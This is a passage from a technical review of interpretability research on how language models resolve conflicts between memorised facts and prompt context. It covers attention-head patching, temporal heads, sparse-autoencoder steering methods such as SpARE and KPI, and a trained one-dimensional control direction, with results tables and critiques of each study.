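| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 51.5% | 14.2% |

Pham and colleagues take this as a sign that probably no single circuit handles all such conflicts. They propose that separate circuits retrieve separate facts, and that the model states whichever answer the prompt activates more strongly. They call the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

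The low numbers for GPT-2 XL are weak evidence, because five heads out of 1,200 would be too few to flip many answers anyway. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B allow a fairer comparison, since their shared sets were nearly as large as the individual lists. On invented facts, the shared heads were more than half as effective as 30 individually chosen heads (47% against 81%, and 52% against 92%). These results seem to fall between a dedicated mechanism and fully separate circuits.

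The overlap between the lists also counts somewhat against separate circuits. More than half of the 30 heads that contributed most to one answer also contributed strongly to the competing answer, so if each fact has its own circuit, the two circuits share much of their final stage. The facts could still be separate at an earlier stage, for example in the MLP layers. But Pham and colleagues edited only attention heads, so their experiments can't distinguish separate circuits from shared heads that carry different contents.

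There may also be no fixed set of heads that favours one of the two facts across prompts. In a context-memory conflict, one answer is copied from the context and the other is recalled, so a head that copies favours the context's answer on many prompts. Ukopnwm and Ohfgrgr don't differ in this way, because the model recalls both, and only the experimenters' labels make one of them the main answer.

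Those labels also matter for the flip rates, because Pham and colleagues counted only switches from the contradicting answer to the main one. Counting in one direction is probably harmless for invented people, as the equal shifts at layer 44 suggest. For real subjects, the original training may have supported one answer more than the other, and steering away from that answer could be harder. Testing this would require a second twin, because the clean twin was never trained on the contradicting answers.

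Pham and colleagues also ran each experiment once, which they argue is enough because the edits involve no randomness. Repeating an edit on the same trained model would give the same result, but training another pair of models might give a different one. With about 490 prompts per test, a rate near 50% also has a sampling uncertainty of about four percentage points in either direction.

They also did not measure how the edits affect unrelated outputs. A flip shows that the model now gives Niels's main university, but not whether it can still name his employer or continue an ordinary sentence. This gap is serious because the edit multiplies 30 heads by 5.

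### Conflicts that nobody planted

A model trained on 3,000 biographies, each repeated dozens of times, may store contradictions differently from one whose training data includes years of text stating an old fact and only recent text stating its replacement. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of conflict without any fine-tuning. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, such as a new head of state or chief executive, and tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

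A record counted as a conflict if the model gave the old office-holder a higher probability than the new one when asked who holds the post, but gave the new one a higher probability when the question included a date. The new name also had to be reasonably probable with the date, to exclude facts the model had never learned. Between 4% and 10% of the remaining records qualified. The qualifying records differed greatly between models, and only six qualified in all four.

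Hossain and colleagues then copied the residual stream at the last token from the dated question into the undated one. At the best layer, this flipped the preference in 72% to 85% of cases, and the effective layers were again in the upper part of each network. That agrees with the results for planted conflicts, but the method favours late layers because replacing the entire residual stream after the last layer would reproduce the dated question's next-token prediction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer was the last one. Pham and colleagues' patches replaced only attention outputs, so their finding is less affected by this weakness.

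In this study too, a flip is a change in which of two names scores higher. When the models wrote freely, they often produced definitions or other text without a name, and no intervention reliably made them state the new office-holder.

Hossain and colleagues compared their steering vector with a random vector of the same length, a control that the planted-conflict study lacks for most of its edits. They calculated a fixed steering vector from the average difference between dated and undated questions and added it to the residual stream. This vector flipped 29% to 62% of cases, while the random one flipped 18% to 31%. In Mistral 7B, the two rates differed by only five percentage points. Many of these preferences are evidently weak enough for a random vector to reverse, so a flip rate for natural conflicts means little without this comparison.

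Putting a date at the start of the question worked better than the vector in every model, recovering the new answer in 61% to 81% of cases. An instruction to give the most current fact recovered it in only 15% to 42%. Both the prompts and the vector were tested on cases already known to be conflicts. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector to find such cases, but it performed little better than chance.

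### Heads that respond to the year

The success of dates suggests intervening on the model components that use them, if such components exist. Dates distinguish a footballer's past and present clubs, but not Niels's two universities. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) searched chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, as well as Phi-3 mini (3.8 billion parameters), for attention heads that use dates.

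Park and colleagues used prompts that put a year in front of a changing fact, such as David Beckham's team or the president of South Korea. They pruned the model's connections that contributed little to the correct answer, then did the same for undated facts, such as the colour inside a fruit, and compared the remaining networks. A few attention heads, which they call temporal heads, appeared in almost all the networks for dated facts and in none of those for undated facts. Llama 2 has two, 15.0 and 18.3, while Qwen1.5 has 17.15 and Phi-3 has 10.13.

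These heads were absent from the networks for Roman numerals and for the number of sides of a shape, so numbers alone did not make them appear. They did appear, though less strongly, when the prompt identified the year by an event, as in "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens".

Park and colleagues then set the temporal heads to zero. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer for dated and undated facts, and the score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

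| Model | Dated facts | Undated facts | TriviaQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Encouragingly, performance on undated facts and general questions hardly changed, a check that Pham and colleagues did not make. But the loss on dated facts was small in two of the models and uneven across categories in all three. In Phi-3, almost the whole drop came from questions about national defence budgets, where the probability of the correct answer fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. The average over the other six categories fell by less than one point. In Llama 2, nearly half of the total drop came from the most popular films of each year, a category with only 33 cases. The figure for presidents fell from 80.7% to 75.6%, and the figure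 for sports teams from 41.9% to 40.0%.

Park and colleagues report that the edited models often preferred an answer from the wrong year, such as an earlier or later president. This outcome is hard to avoid because their measure divides all the probability among the answers that were correct at some point in the period. Any probability the right answer loses must therefore go to an answer from another year. The results show that the heads help the model pick the right year's answer, but not whether the model would name another president or say something else without them.

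Boosting temporal heads could correct some mistakes. Park and colleagues ran prompts that the model answered correctly for a given year and averaged one head's value vectors across them. They then added 1, 3 or 6 times that average at the date in a prompt the model had answered incorrectly. In their main example, Llama 2 changed its answer for Russia's president in 2009 from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. Of the heads they tried in Llama 2, boosting temporal head 18.3 corrected answers most often. Boosting the temporal head also worked best in Qwen1.5.

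The method had almost no effect in Phi-3, although removing that model's temporal head had produced the largest average drop. Park and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size. Alternatively, the head may never have controlled the choice of year in general, since removing it mainly affects answers about defence budgets. They tested boosting only on dated facts. They believe it preserves other knowledge because it changes just one head, but the ablation results can't confirm this, since adding six times a head's usual value is a very different edit from removing it.

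*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) worked on features instead of heads, removing patterns of activity that respond to dates from many periods. The model stopped tying its answers to explicit dates, but it did not give good undated answers instead, and more of its outputs were wrong. Removing random features also lowered the quality of the answers without affecting the use of dates, so some of the damage was not specific to removing date features.

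### Two routes from a year to an answer

A later study by Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, helps explain why removing a few temporal heads has so little effect. They gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters pairs of prompts that differ only in the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The correct answers are Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They tested each model only on facts it got right for both years.

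The year affects the answer in two ways. In the early and middle layers, the tokens of the name "Cristiano Ronaldo" attend to the year, and the vector at the end of the name comes to favour his club in that year. Copying that vector from the 2010 run into the 2020 run raised the logit of "Real Madrid", lowered that of "Juventus", and left his other clubs nearly unchanged. From the middle layers on, the last token of the prompt also attends to the year directly.

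The effects of the two routes are roughly additive, and both contribute on most questions. Their balance depends on the kind of fact. The route through the name supplied 64% to 75% of the combined effect for political offices, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. Editing one route should therefore leave part of the year's influence intact and affect some subjects more than others, much as Park and colleagues found.

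Niwa and colleagues also looked for the heads whose attention to the name changed most with the year, and removed what those heads carry from the name to the last token. Only 2% to 5% of answers changed, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads with similar-sized contributions. Removing the same kind of contribution from heads that respond to what the question asks for, such as a team or an office, changed 52% to 67%. This shows that a head can respond strongly to the year without being important for delivering the answer. It doesn't refute the work on temporal heads, which removed different heads entirely.

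The direct route depends almost entirely on MLP layers. Niwa and colleagues took what attention carries from "2010" to the last token and added it to the 2020 run. This restored 37% to 49% of the difference between the two runs' logits, but no more than 1% when they held the MLP outputs at the last token fixed. Attention brings the year to the end of the prompt, and the upper MLP layers turn it into a preference for Real Madrid. If conflicts like Niels's work in a similar way, a search limited to attention heads would miss the step that decides between the answers.

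## Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Attention heads and MLP layers both write to the residual stream, so an experimenter can edit the stream without knowing which of them determines the model's choice between two conflicting answers. But the stream also carries a lot of other information. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, tried to change only the part relevant to the choice, using a method called SpARE. In one of their examples, the prompt contains a false claim that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wrote the song "Shake It Off", and a question about who wrote it. With SpARE, Llama 2 7B answered "Geoffrey Hinton" or "Taylor Swift", depending on the direction of the edit.

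### Rewriting an activation as features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns a residual stream vector h into a list of feature values z, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of h:

z = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>(h − b) + b<sub>enc</sub>)

ĥ = z<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub> + … + z<sub>n</sub>f<sub>n</sub> + b.

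Each feature f<sub>i</sub> is a fixed direction in the residual stream, and z<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly it is present. The function σ never outputs a negative number, so z<sub>i</sub> is zero when the feature is absent and positive when it is present. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping most of the values in z at zero. For Llama 3 8B, h has 4,096 numbers and the dictionary has 131,072 features.

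A single number in h usually helps represent many unrelated things, but each feature is meant to represent only one. An ordinary steering vector, such as the average difference between two groups of activations, includes every way the groups happen to differ. With a list of features, the experimenter can discard those unrelated to the choice of answer.

The approximation is too rough to replace h. When Zhao and colleagues changed some feature values and passed the decoded result to the next layer, accuracy fell to nearly zero. SpARE therefore keeps h and adds only the changes to it.

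### A signal of conflict in the middle layers

In a preliminary study, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) checked whether a conflict can be detected in the residual stream before the model answers. They gave Llama 3 8B questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted the model's memorised answer. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish the two cases using the activation at the last token of the prompt. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

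In the earliest layers, the probes did no better than chance. Their accuracy started rising around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14 and then declined slightly. A second set of probes predicted which answer the model would give when the passage contradicted its memory, and these improved until layer 16 or 17. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mei and colleagues also found activations that indicate whether a model is using the prompt or its memory.

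Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model first detects the conflict and then selects an answer. The gap of two or three layers is weak evidence for this, because the two sets of probes had different tasks, and probes, like the logit lens, show only correlation. The first set may also have detected something simpler than a conflict. Replacing one name in a passage can make the passage read oddly, and a probe could detect that without a comparison with memory.

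### From answers to an edit

SpARE uses the autoencoder to find features that go with each answer:

1. Run the model on questions with contradicting passages, and sort the runs by whether it gave the context answer or the memorised one. Encode the residual stream at the last token of each prompt.
2. Score each feature by how much its value reveals about the answer.
3. Keep the highest-scoring features in each layer.
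4. Label a feature as a context feature if its average value is higher in the runs with the context answer, and otherwise as a memory feature. Save its average in the group where it is higher.

The score in step 2 is the mutual information between the feature's value Z<sub>i</sub> and the answer Y:

I(Z<sub>i</sub>; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z)P(y))],

summed over feature values z and the two answers y. It is zero for a feature whose value says nothing about the answer. With equally common answers, it reaches its maximum of log 2 for a feature that is active in every run with one answer and in none with the other.

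Zhao and colleagues kept enough features to make up 1% of a layer's total mutual information in Gemma 2 9B, 6% in Llama 2 7B and 7% in Llama 3 8B. For Gemma, this gave about 400 features over six layers, roughly 240 for context and 160 for memory. That is about 0.05% of the dictionaries, which understates the size of the edit because most features are zero on any given prompt.

Let c<sub>i</sub> be the saved average for a context feature and m<sub>i</sub> the one for a memory feature, with both set to zero for features that don't belong to that group. To favour the memorised answer on a new prompt, SpARE computes how much of each feature to remove and how much to add:

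z<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> = min(z<sub>i</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>) and z<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> = max(m<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>i</sub>, 0).

It then edits the residual stream at the last token:

h′ = h + α Σ<sub>i</sub> (z<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> − z<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>) f<sub>i</sub>.

Favouring the context answer works the same way with c<sub>i</sub> and m<sub>i</sub> exchanged.

In an invented example, a context feature has a value of 2 and a saved average of 3, while a memory feature has a value of 1 and a saved average of 4. SpARE removes 2 from the first and adds 3 to the second. With α = 1, the context feature ends at 0 and the memory feature at 4, both normal values. But Zhao and colleagues used strengths (α) from 1.8 to 3. With α = 2, the context feature would end at −2, which the encoder can't produce, and the memory feature at 7, well above its usual level. The limits in the formula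 adapt the edit to each prompt but don't keep it within the model's normal range.

### Results on NQ-Swap and MacNoise

NQ-Swap is one of the datasets Li and colleagues used to test JuICE, and MacNoise has the same design. Each item includes the original passage and one with a substituted answer. Zhao and colleagues put three worked examples before each test question and scored outputs by exact match. The passages in the examples agreed with what the model had memorised, so the examples showed the expected format without favouring either source.

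They compared SpARE with several other methods:

- **Task vectors** replace the residual stream at one layer with an activation from other prompts.
- **ActAdd** adds the activation for the wanted behaviour and subtracts the one for the unwanted behaviour.
- **SEA** computes its edit from wanted, unwanted and neutral outputs. The table shows the non-linear version.
- **DoLa** changes decoding by contrasting the predictions of earlier and later layers.
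- **Context-aware decoding**, which Li and colleagues also tested, can weaken the passage's effect as well as amplify it.
- **Changed examples** leave the activations alone and use worked examples that show the model which source to follow.

The table gives the percentage of requested answers, averaged over Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | NQ-Swap, memorised | NQ-Swap, context | MacNoise, memorised | MacNoise, context |
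|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25 | 43 | 19 | 64 |
| Task vectors | 26 | 42 | 24 | 78 |
| ActAdd | 32 | 49 | 28 | 67 |
| SEA | 18 | 56 | 20 | 67 |
| DoLa | 21 | 31 | 17 | 48 |
| Context-aware decoding | 35 | 61 | 31 | 71 |
| Changed examples | 40 | 69 | 28 | 49 |
| SpARE | 45 | 74 | 34 | 89 |

SpARE also performed best in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and direction, though sometimes narrowly. On NQ-Swap, the next best method was changing the examples in the prompt, which requires no access to activations. Steering towards the memorised answer was again harder. Even with SpARE, the models gave the memorised answer to fewer than half of the NQ-Swap questions and about a third of the MacNoise questions.

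The table can't show how much of SpARE's lead comes from using features, because Zhao and colleagues tried the other activation edits at different layers and reported the best result for each, while SpARE edits four layers in the Llama models and six in Gemma. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) later found in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that SpARE succeeded on 69.7% of conflicts in Llama 2 7B, against 63.6% for a plain average-difference vector. In Gemma 2 2B, the plain vector did about as well as SpARE (60.3% against 59.8%), so the autoencoder's extra precision doesn't seem to help every model.

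### Removing, adding and choosing features

Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of the edit separately on NQ-Swap. Subtracting and adding the saved averages without adjusting them to the prompt had almost no effect. Adding the wanted features without removing the unwanted ones did worse than no edit at all. When they only removed features, the models gave neither the context answer nor the memorised one on any question. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that SpARE removes the features behind the original choice, but an edit that damaged the model's ability to answer would have the same result. Removing an equal number of random features would help distinguish these explanations.

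They also edited Llama 3 8B at layer 15 and followed the effect through later layers. When the unedited model answers from the context, its residual stream has a few unusually large values from about layer 19 onwards. This pattern is weaker when the model gives a memorised answer. Steering towards the context strengthened the pattern, and steering towards memory weakened it. The edited runs therefore resemble unedited ones in at least this respect, although the pattern could be a result of the model's choice of answer rather than part of how it chooses.

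Later experiments suggest that many of the selected features have little effect. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, strengthened context features one at a time in two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Some single features changed more answers than SpARE's whole set for the same layer, and the most useful feature in layer 30 had a fairly low mutual information score. A feature can correlate with an answer without influencing it, for example because something else causes both.

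Their own method, KPI, strengthens each high-scoring feature in turn and records which other features rise. It keeps the features that rise when many others are strengthened, provided they are in or before the layer where steering works best. This left 8 to 15 features per model and dataset. They tested KPI on questions where the unedited model had ignored the altered passage, so the figures below are close to flip rates towards the context answer.

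| Model | NQ-Swap, SpARE | NQ-Swap, KPI | MacNoise, SpARE | MacNoise, KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69% | 73% | 56% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 79% | 43% | 76% |

More than half of KPI's total gain comes from Gemma on MacNoise, where Zhang and colleagues attribute SpARE's weak result to its choice of layers. Elsewhere the gains are between 2 and 10 points. Still, matching SpARE with so few features is good evidence that most of SpARE's several hundred features are unnecessary. KPI also works by only adding features, an approach that failed in SpARE's own tests, so removing the unwanted features is evidently not essential if the added ones are better chosen.

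Zhang and colleagues also found that amplifying the strongest features at the last token in Gemma made most heads in a later layer attend more to the substitute answer in the passage. The edit may therefore work partly through the same kind of copying that earlier experiments changed head by head.

Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the ranking. They replaced the lower half of a top-100 list with features drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150, and some of the 32 resulting sets worked better than the original. A few would probably work better by luck, but using more features didn't reliably help either. One likely reason is that autoencoders often split a concept into several similar features, only some of which get high scores. Adding close neighbours of the top features raised SpARE's success rate by 1.6 points in Llama 2 7B and 0.3 in Gemma 2 2B, which is too little to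 show that splitting was the main problem.

### Choosing the layers

SpARE works best in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which are also where probes detect a conflict most accurately. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, propose a more elaborate way to choose layers. For each layer, REAL trains an autoencoder of a different kind, which compresses the activation into a short sequence of codes. Two small networks then estimate how probable that sequence is in runs with the wanted behaviour (p<sub>+</sub>) and in runs without it (p<sub>−</sub>). Each run x gets the score

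r(x) = log p<sub>+</sub>(x) − log p<sub>−</sub>(x).

The layer's own score is the probability that a randomly chosen run with the behaviour has a higher r than a randomly chosen run without it. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and a score of 1 means that r perfectly separates the two kinds of run.

In Llama 3 8B, layers 11 to 16 all scored above 0.98, and layer 5 had the next highest score, 0.894. Zhan and colleagues edited these seven layers instead of the four that SpARE edits (13 to 16), but otherwise built the edit from autoencoder features as SpARE does.

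| Llama 3 8B | SpARE | With REAL's layers |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, memorised | 47.5% | 49.3% |
| NQ-Swap, context | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| MacNoise, memorised | 30.7% | 32.6% |
| MacNoise, context | 92.2% | 92.8% |

All four results improved, but by less than three points. The comparison changes both the number of layers and the method of choosing them, so editing any seven layers around the middle might work equally well.

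The layer scores look unstable. They fall from 0.888 at layer 6 to 0.556 at layer 7, then jump from 0.704 at layer 10 to 0.998 at layer 11. Layer 20 scored 0.148, so its ranking was mostly backwards. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so information about the choice is unlikely to disappear and return this abruptly. Uneven training of the scoring networks is a more plausible cause.

### Autoencoders and unfamiliar passages

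SpARE needs a trained autoencoder for every layer it edits. Public ones exist for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but Zhao and colleagues had to train their own for Llama 2 7B, which took about 300 hours per layer on an A100 graphics processor. For models with 70 billion parameters or more, Zhang and colleagues found no suitable public set covering consecutive layers. Finding the features takes much less computation than training the autoencoders, since about 128 example activations are enough.

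The main tests also cover only short answers to questions about a single altered passage. Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether SpARE would work for long answers or for questions that require several steps of reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that SpARE transfers poorly to other datasets. Zhang and colleagues applied the settings chosen on NQ-Swap to FaithEval, a dataset whose passages are written from scratch to support a false answer. Without an edit, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 51.7% of the time. SpARE was meant to raise this figure but lowered it to 22.4%, and in Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 48.0% to 13.1%. The figure for Gemma 2 9B hardly changed. KPI, which uses smaller sets of features, raised the figure to between 58% and 61% in all three models. Both methods used the same autoencoders, so the failure comes from how SpARE chose and applied the features, not from the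 autoencoders.

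## A trained one-dimensional control for context use

Whereas SpARE edits hundreds of features across several layers, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, edited one coordinate in one layer. They trained a direction in the residual stream so that an activation's position along it would determine whether the model followed the prompt or its memory. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing this position could make the model follow either source on most questions, even in some versions of the model not trained for the task.

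### One passage, two correct answers

Minder and colleagues indicate in the prompt which answer counts as correct, whereas in most of the earlier experiments only the experimenter knew this. Each prompt contains a false passage, a question, and an instruction either to consider only the context or to ignore it. One passage describes the Finnish-born artist Pasi Rautiainen as an honorary citizen of Tunisia, and the question asks for his citizenship. The correct answer is "Tunisia" under the first instruction and "Finland" under the second. The two prompts differ only in the instruction, so any difference in their activations comes from it.

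The score is pair accuracy, the share of questions for which the model answers both versions correctly. A model that always follows the passage or always ignores it scores zero.

The passages come from Fakepedia, a dataset of false encyclopedia-style paragraphs written by a language model, covering 23 kinds of fact. Some passages hint at the memorised answer. The one about Rautiainen calls him Finnish-born, and another says Tehran is the capital of Madagascar but mentions Persian influences. A model could therefore sometimes get that answer from the prompt, as with "Honda Aviator".

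The assistant ("instruct") version of Llama 3.1 8B began with a pair accuracy of 45%. Fine-tuning its attention layers on 2,048 examples raised this to 95%, so the researchers had a model that reliably did both things they wanted to compare.

### Finding the layers

They next looked for the layers where the instruction takes effect. They ran the model on both versions of a prompt and copied attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. With 32 layers there are more than four billion possible sets of layers to patch, so they built up one set in steps:

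1. Patch from the first layer upwards until the other run's answer becomes highly probable at some layer.
2. Drop layers from the bottom of that range for as long as the answer stays probable.
3. If later layers suppress the answer again, patch those too, until it clearly leads at the output.

To read the answers at intermediate layers, they inserted each activation into a separate prompt that leads the model to name the token the activation encodes.

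Patching layers 12 to 16 switched the model from the context answer to the memorised one, and patching layers 13 to 15 was enough for the opposite switch. When the model switched to the context answer, that answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. This suggests that the patched layers pass on which source to use and later layers retrieve the answer. A further search, using prompts with the same instruction but different answers, supports this reading. It identified layers 15 to 21 and layer 24 for the memorised answer, while patching only layers after 23 could change the context answer.

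The division is not sharp, since these ranges overlap and other sets of layers also worked. The search considered only attention. When Minder and colleagues replaced every MLP output at the last token, the substituted memorised answer reached a probability of 54%, compared with 86% for a few attention layers. They conclude that these MLP layers have a limited direct role, but 54% is high for that conclusion. Leaving out the MLPs matters less for the next step, because the residual stream contains the output of both attention and MLP layers.

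### Training the direction

They chose layer 16, the last in the range, and searched the residual stream there for a single direction u of length 1. Let h<sub>t</sub> be the activation at the last token in the run they wanted to change, and h<sub>s</sub> the activation from the run with the opposite instruction. The edit swaps one coordinate, the position along u:

h̃ = h<sub>t</sub> − (u · h<sub>t</sub>)u + (u · h<sub>s</sub>)u.

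The rest of the model then runs on h̃. Training adjusts u, with the model's weights fixed, to make the other run's answer as probable as possible. Over N pairs, it minimises the cross-entropy loss

J(u) = −(1/N) Σ<sub>n</sub> log p̃(a<sub>n</sub>),

where a<sub>n</sub> is the correct answer under the opposite instruction and p̃ is its probability after the edit. The pairs cover both directions of the switch, and Minder and colleagues used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly under both instructions. The method is a form of distributed alignment search, or DAS, which Geiger and colleagues had developed.

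SpARE selects features that correlate with an answer, whereas DAS selects a direction because changing it produces the answer. This makes DAS a more powerful way to find a control, but it also makes the result harder to interpret.

### Setting the value by hand

Once u is known, the second run is unnecessary. The experimenter picks a constant c and sets the coordinate to it:

h̃ = h + (c − u · h)u.

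Minder and colleagues tried different constants on a validation set and chose c = 6 for the context answer and c = −6 for the memorised one. They also deleted the instruction from the prompt, so only the edit indicated which source to use.

As an invented example with vectors of three numbers instead of Llama's 4,096, let u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 5). Then u · h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

| Requested answer | c | Change along u | Edited activation |
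|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 6 | +4 | (4.4, 4.2, 5) |
| Memorised | −6 | −8 | (−2.8, −5.4, 5) |

The dot product of u with the edited activation is 6 in the first row and −6 in the second. If the dot product for another prompt were −1 before the edit, the edit would add 7 to bring it to the context setting of 6.

When the prompt contains an instruction, Llama's own values mostly lie between about −3 and 2 in the paper's plots. Settings of 6 and −6 are well outside that range. Steering with them shows that the coordinate can control the answer, but swapping in values that the model produces naturally is a better test of whether the coordinate normally controls it.

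### With and without fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues found the direction in the fine-tuned instruct model and used the same direction and constants in other versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including the base model, which had no assistant training. The table compares pair accuracy on Fakepedia with a written instruction in the prompt and with the edit instead of the instruction.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Written instruction | Edit, no instruction |
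|---|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuned on the task | 95% | 83% |
| Instruct, ten examples in the prompt | 92% | 83% |
| Instruct, no examples | 45% | 73% |
| Base, fine-tuned on the task | 83% | 20% |
| Base, ten examples in the prompt | 25% | 88% |
| Base, no examples | 0% | 0% |

A pair accuracy of 83% means that the model gave each of the two answers at least 83% of the time. This is impressive because most earlier edits were much weaker at steering the model towards memory than towards the context. General damage to the model can't explain this result, since a damaged model would not give the right answer at both settings.

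The direction also transferred to models without fine-tuning, which is more surprising. In the ordinary instruct model, the edit controlled the answer better than the written instruction did. The base model could hardly follow the instruction even with ten examples, but with the edit it scored higher than the model in which the direction had been found. Without examples, the base model failed completely, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of training in following instructions.

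The fine-tuned base model is an exception. It had learned to choose between the two sources, with 83% pair accuracy, but the edit achieved only 20%. A version fine-tuned with numerical instructions ("Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1") reached 88%, and the edit 37%. Minder and colleagues suggest that these models' weights have moved furthest from those of the model where they found the direction. The constants may also be wrong for these models. If the constants are right, the base model must have learned to make the same choice largely by some other means.

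### Harder questions and other models

Two further datasets test whether the control extends beyond repeating an answer from the passage. In multi-hop Fakepedia, the model has to combine statements. For example, if London is the capital of France in the passage and Tunis is in the same country as London, the context answer for Tunis is France. The arithmetic dataset redefines part of an expression. For (5 + 1) / 2, the memorised answer is 3, but if the prompt sets 5 = 9, the context answer is 5.

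Minder and colleagues also repeated the whole search in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B and trained a new direction for each. Each cell in the table gives pair accuracy first with a written instruction and then with the edit.

| Model and dataset | Instruct, fine-tuned | Instruct, no examples | Base, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Fakepedia | 95% → 83% | 45% → 73% | 25% → 88% |
| Llama, multi-hop | 92% → 77% | 35% → 69% | 26% → 81% |
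| Llama, arithmetic | 53% → 37% | 31% → 41% | 12% → 35% |
| Gemma, Fakepedia | 84% → 48% | 44% → 60% | 0% → 76% |
| Mistral, Fakepedia | 92% → 74% | 10% → 72% | 23% → 92% |

The edit did worse than the instruction in every fine-tuned model and better in every other case. The fine-tuned models were trained on prompts with an instruction, so a prompt without one may be unlike their training data. That could explain why Gemma's direction worked worst in the model it came from.

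The arithmetic results are much weaker. Minder and colleagues note that models generally do better when the context states the final answer, as in "(5 + 1) / 2 = 7", than when it changes only one step. The direction may therefore mainly control whether the model copies an answer, rather than whether it reasons from what the prompt states.

Gemma required larger constants, 150 for the context and −100 for memory, probably because its activations are larger. Mistral used −5 for the context and 5 for memory. The reversed signs are arbitrary because u and −u describe the same line.

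### Is the direction fundamental?

Minder and colleagues propose that the direction is fundamental to the model, and that fine-tuning and examples only teach the model to set the value along it. To support this, they compared twelve combinations of model version and instruction format. Combinations that performed better with written instructions tended to have a larger gap along u between their activations under the two instructions (a correlation of 0.91 in Llama, and above 0.87 in the other two models).

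The correlation is weak evidence. A model that doesn't distinguish the two instructions will have similar activations and give the same answers under both, so almost any direction that encodes the instruction would show some correlation with performance. The transfer results are better evidence because they show that fine-tuning didn't create the mechanism that responds to the direction.

Other directions may also control context use. In tests on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) identifies two directions that affect use of the context and share only about 2% of their variance. Adding one while continuously removing the other still had a significant effect in three of four tests. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) examines a related choice, between values that hold in different settings, such as reality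 and a painting. Controlling Qwen2.5-3B in that task took more than one dimension. A trained two-dimensional subspace was nearly enough, and four dimensions gave full control.

A single coordinate also puts the two sources at opposite ends, so relying more on context means relying less on memory. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) fits separate directions for memory and context in Llama 3.1 8B and finds them almost exactly perpendicular. When the model writes an explanation, it can draw heavily on both. A one-dimensional control could still work for short questions, where the model has to pick one answer, but this result makes the control seem less general.

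*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) tested Minder and colleagues' direction on tasks where Llama 3 8B tends to give common answers. For example, when asked to decode "jogjefm" by shifting each letter back by one, the model works out the letters of "infidel" but writes "infield". Using the direction did not significantly improve performance on such ciphers, or on counting and acronyms. The tendency to write common words may be a different kind of memory from a stored fact, so this result limits what the direction controls but does not cast doubt on the Fakepedia results.

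### The interpretability illusion

A more basic doubt is whether a trained direction works through the model's usual mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how it might not. Training can blend two unrelated directions. The first differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect later computation. The second hardly varies between the prompts but would change the output if it did. Patching along the blend uses the difference in the first direction to shift the activation along the second, which changes the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

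Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third number. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third number unchanged. The patch adds 2 to each of the first two numbers, so the hidden activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third number would give the same output, even though this patch acts through the second number, which is always zero in the unedited network.

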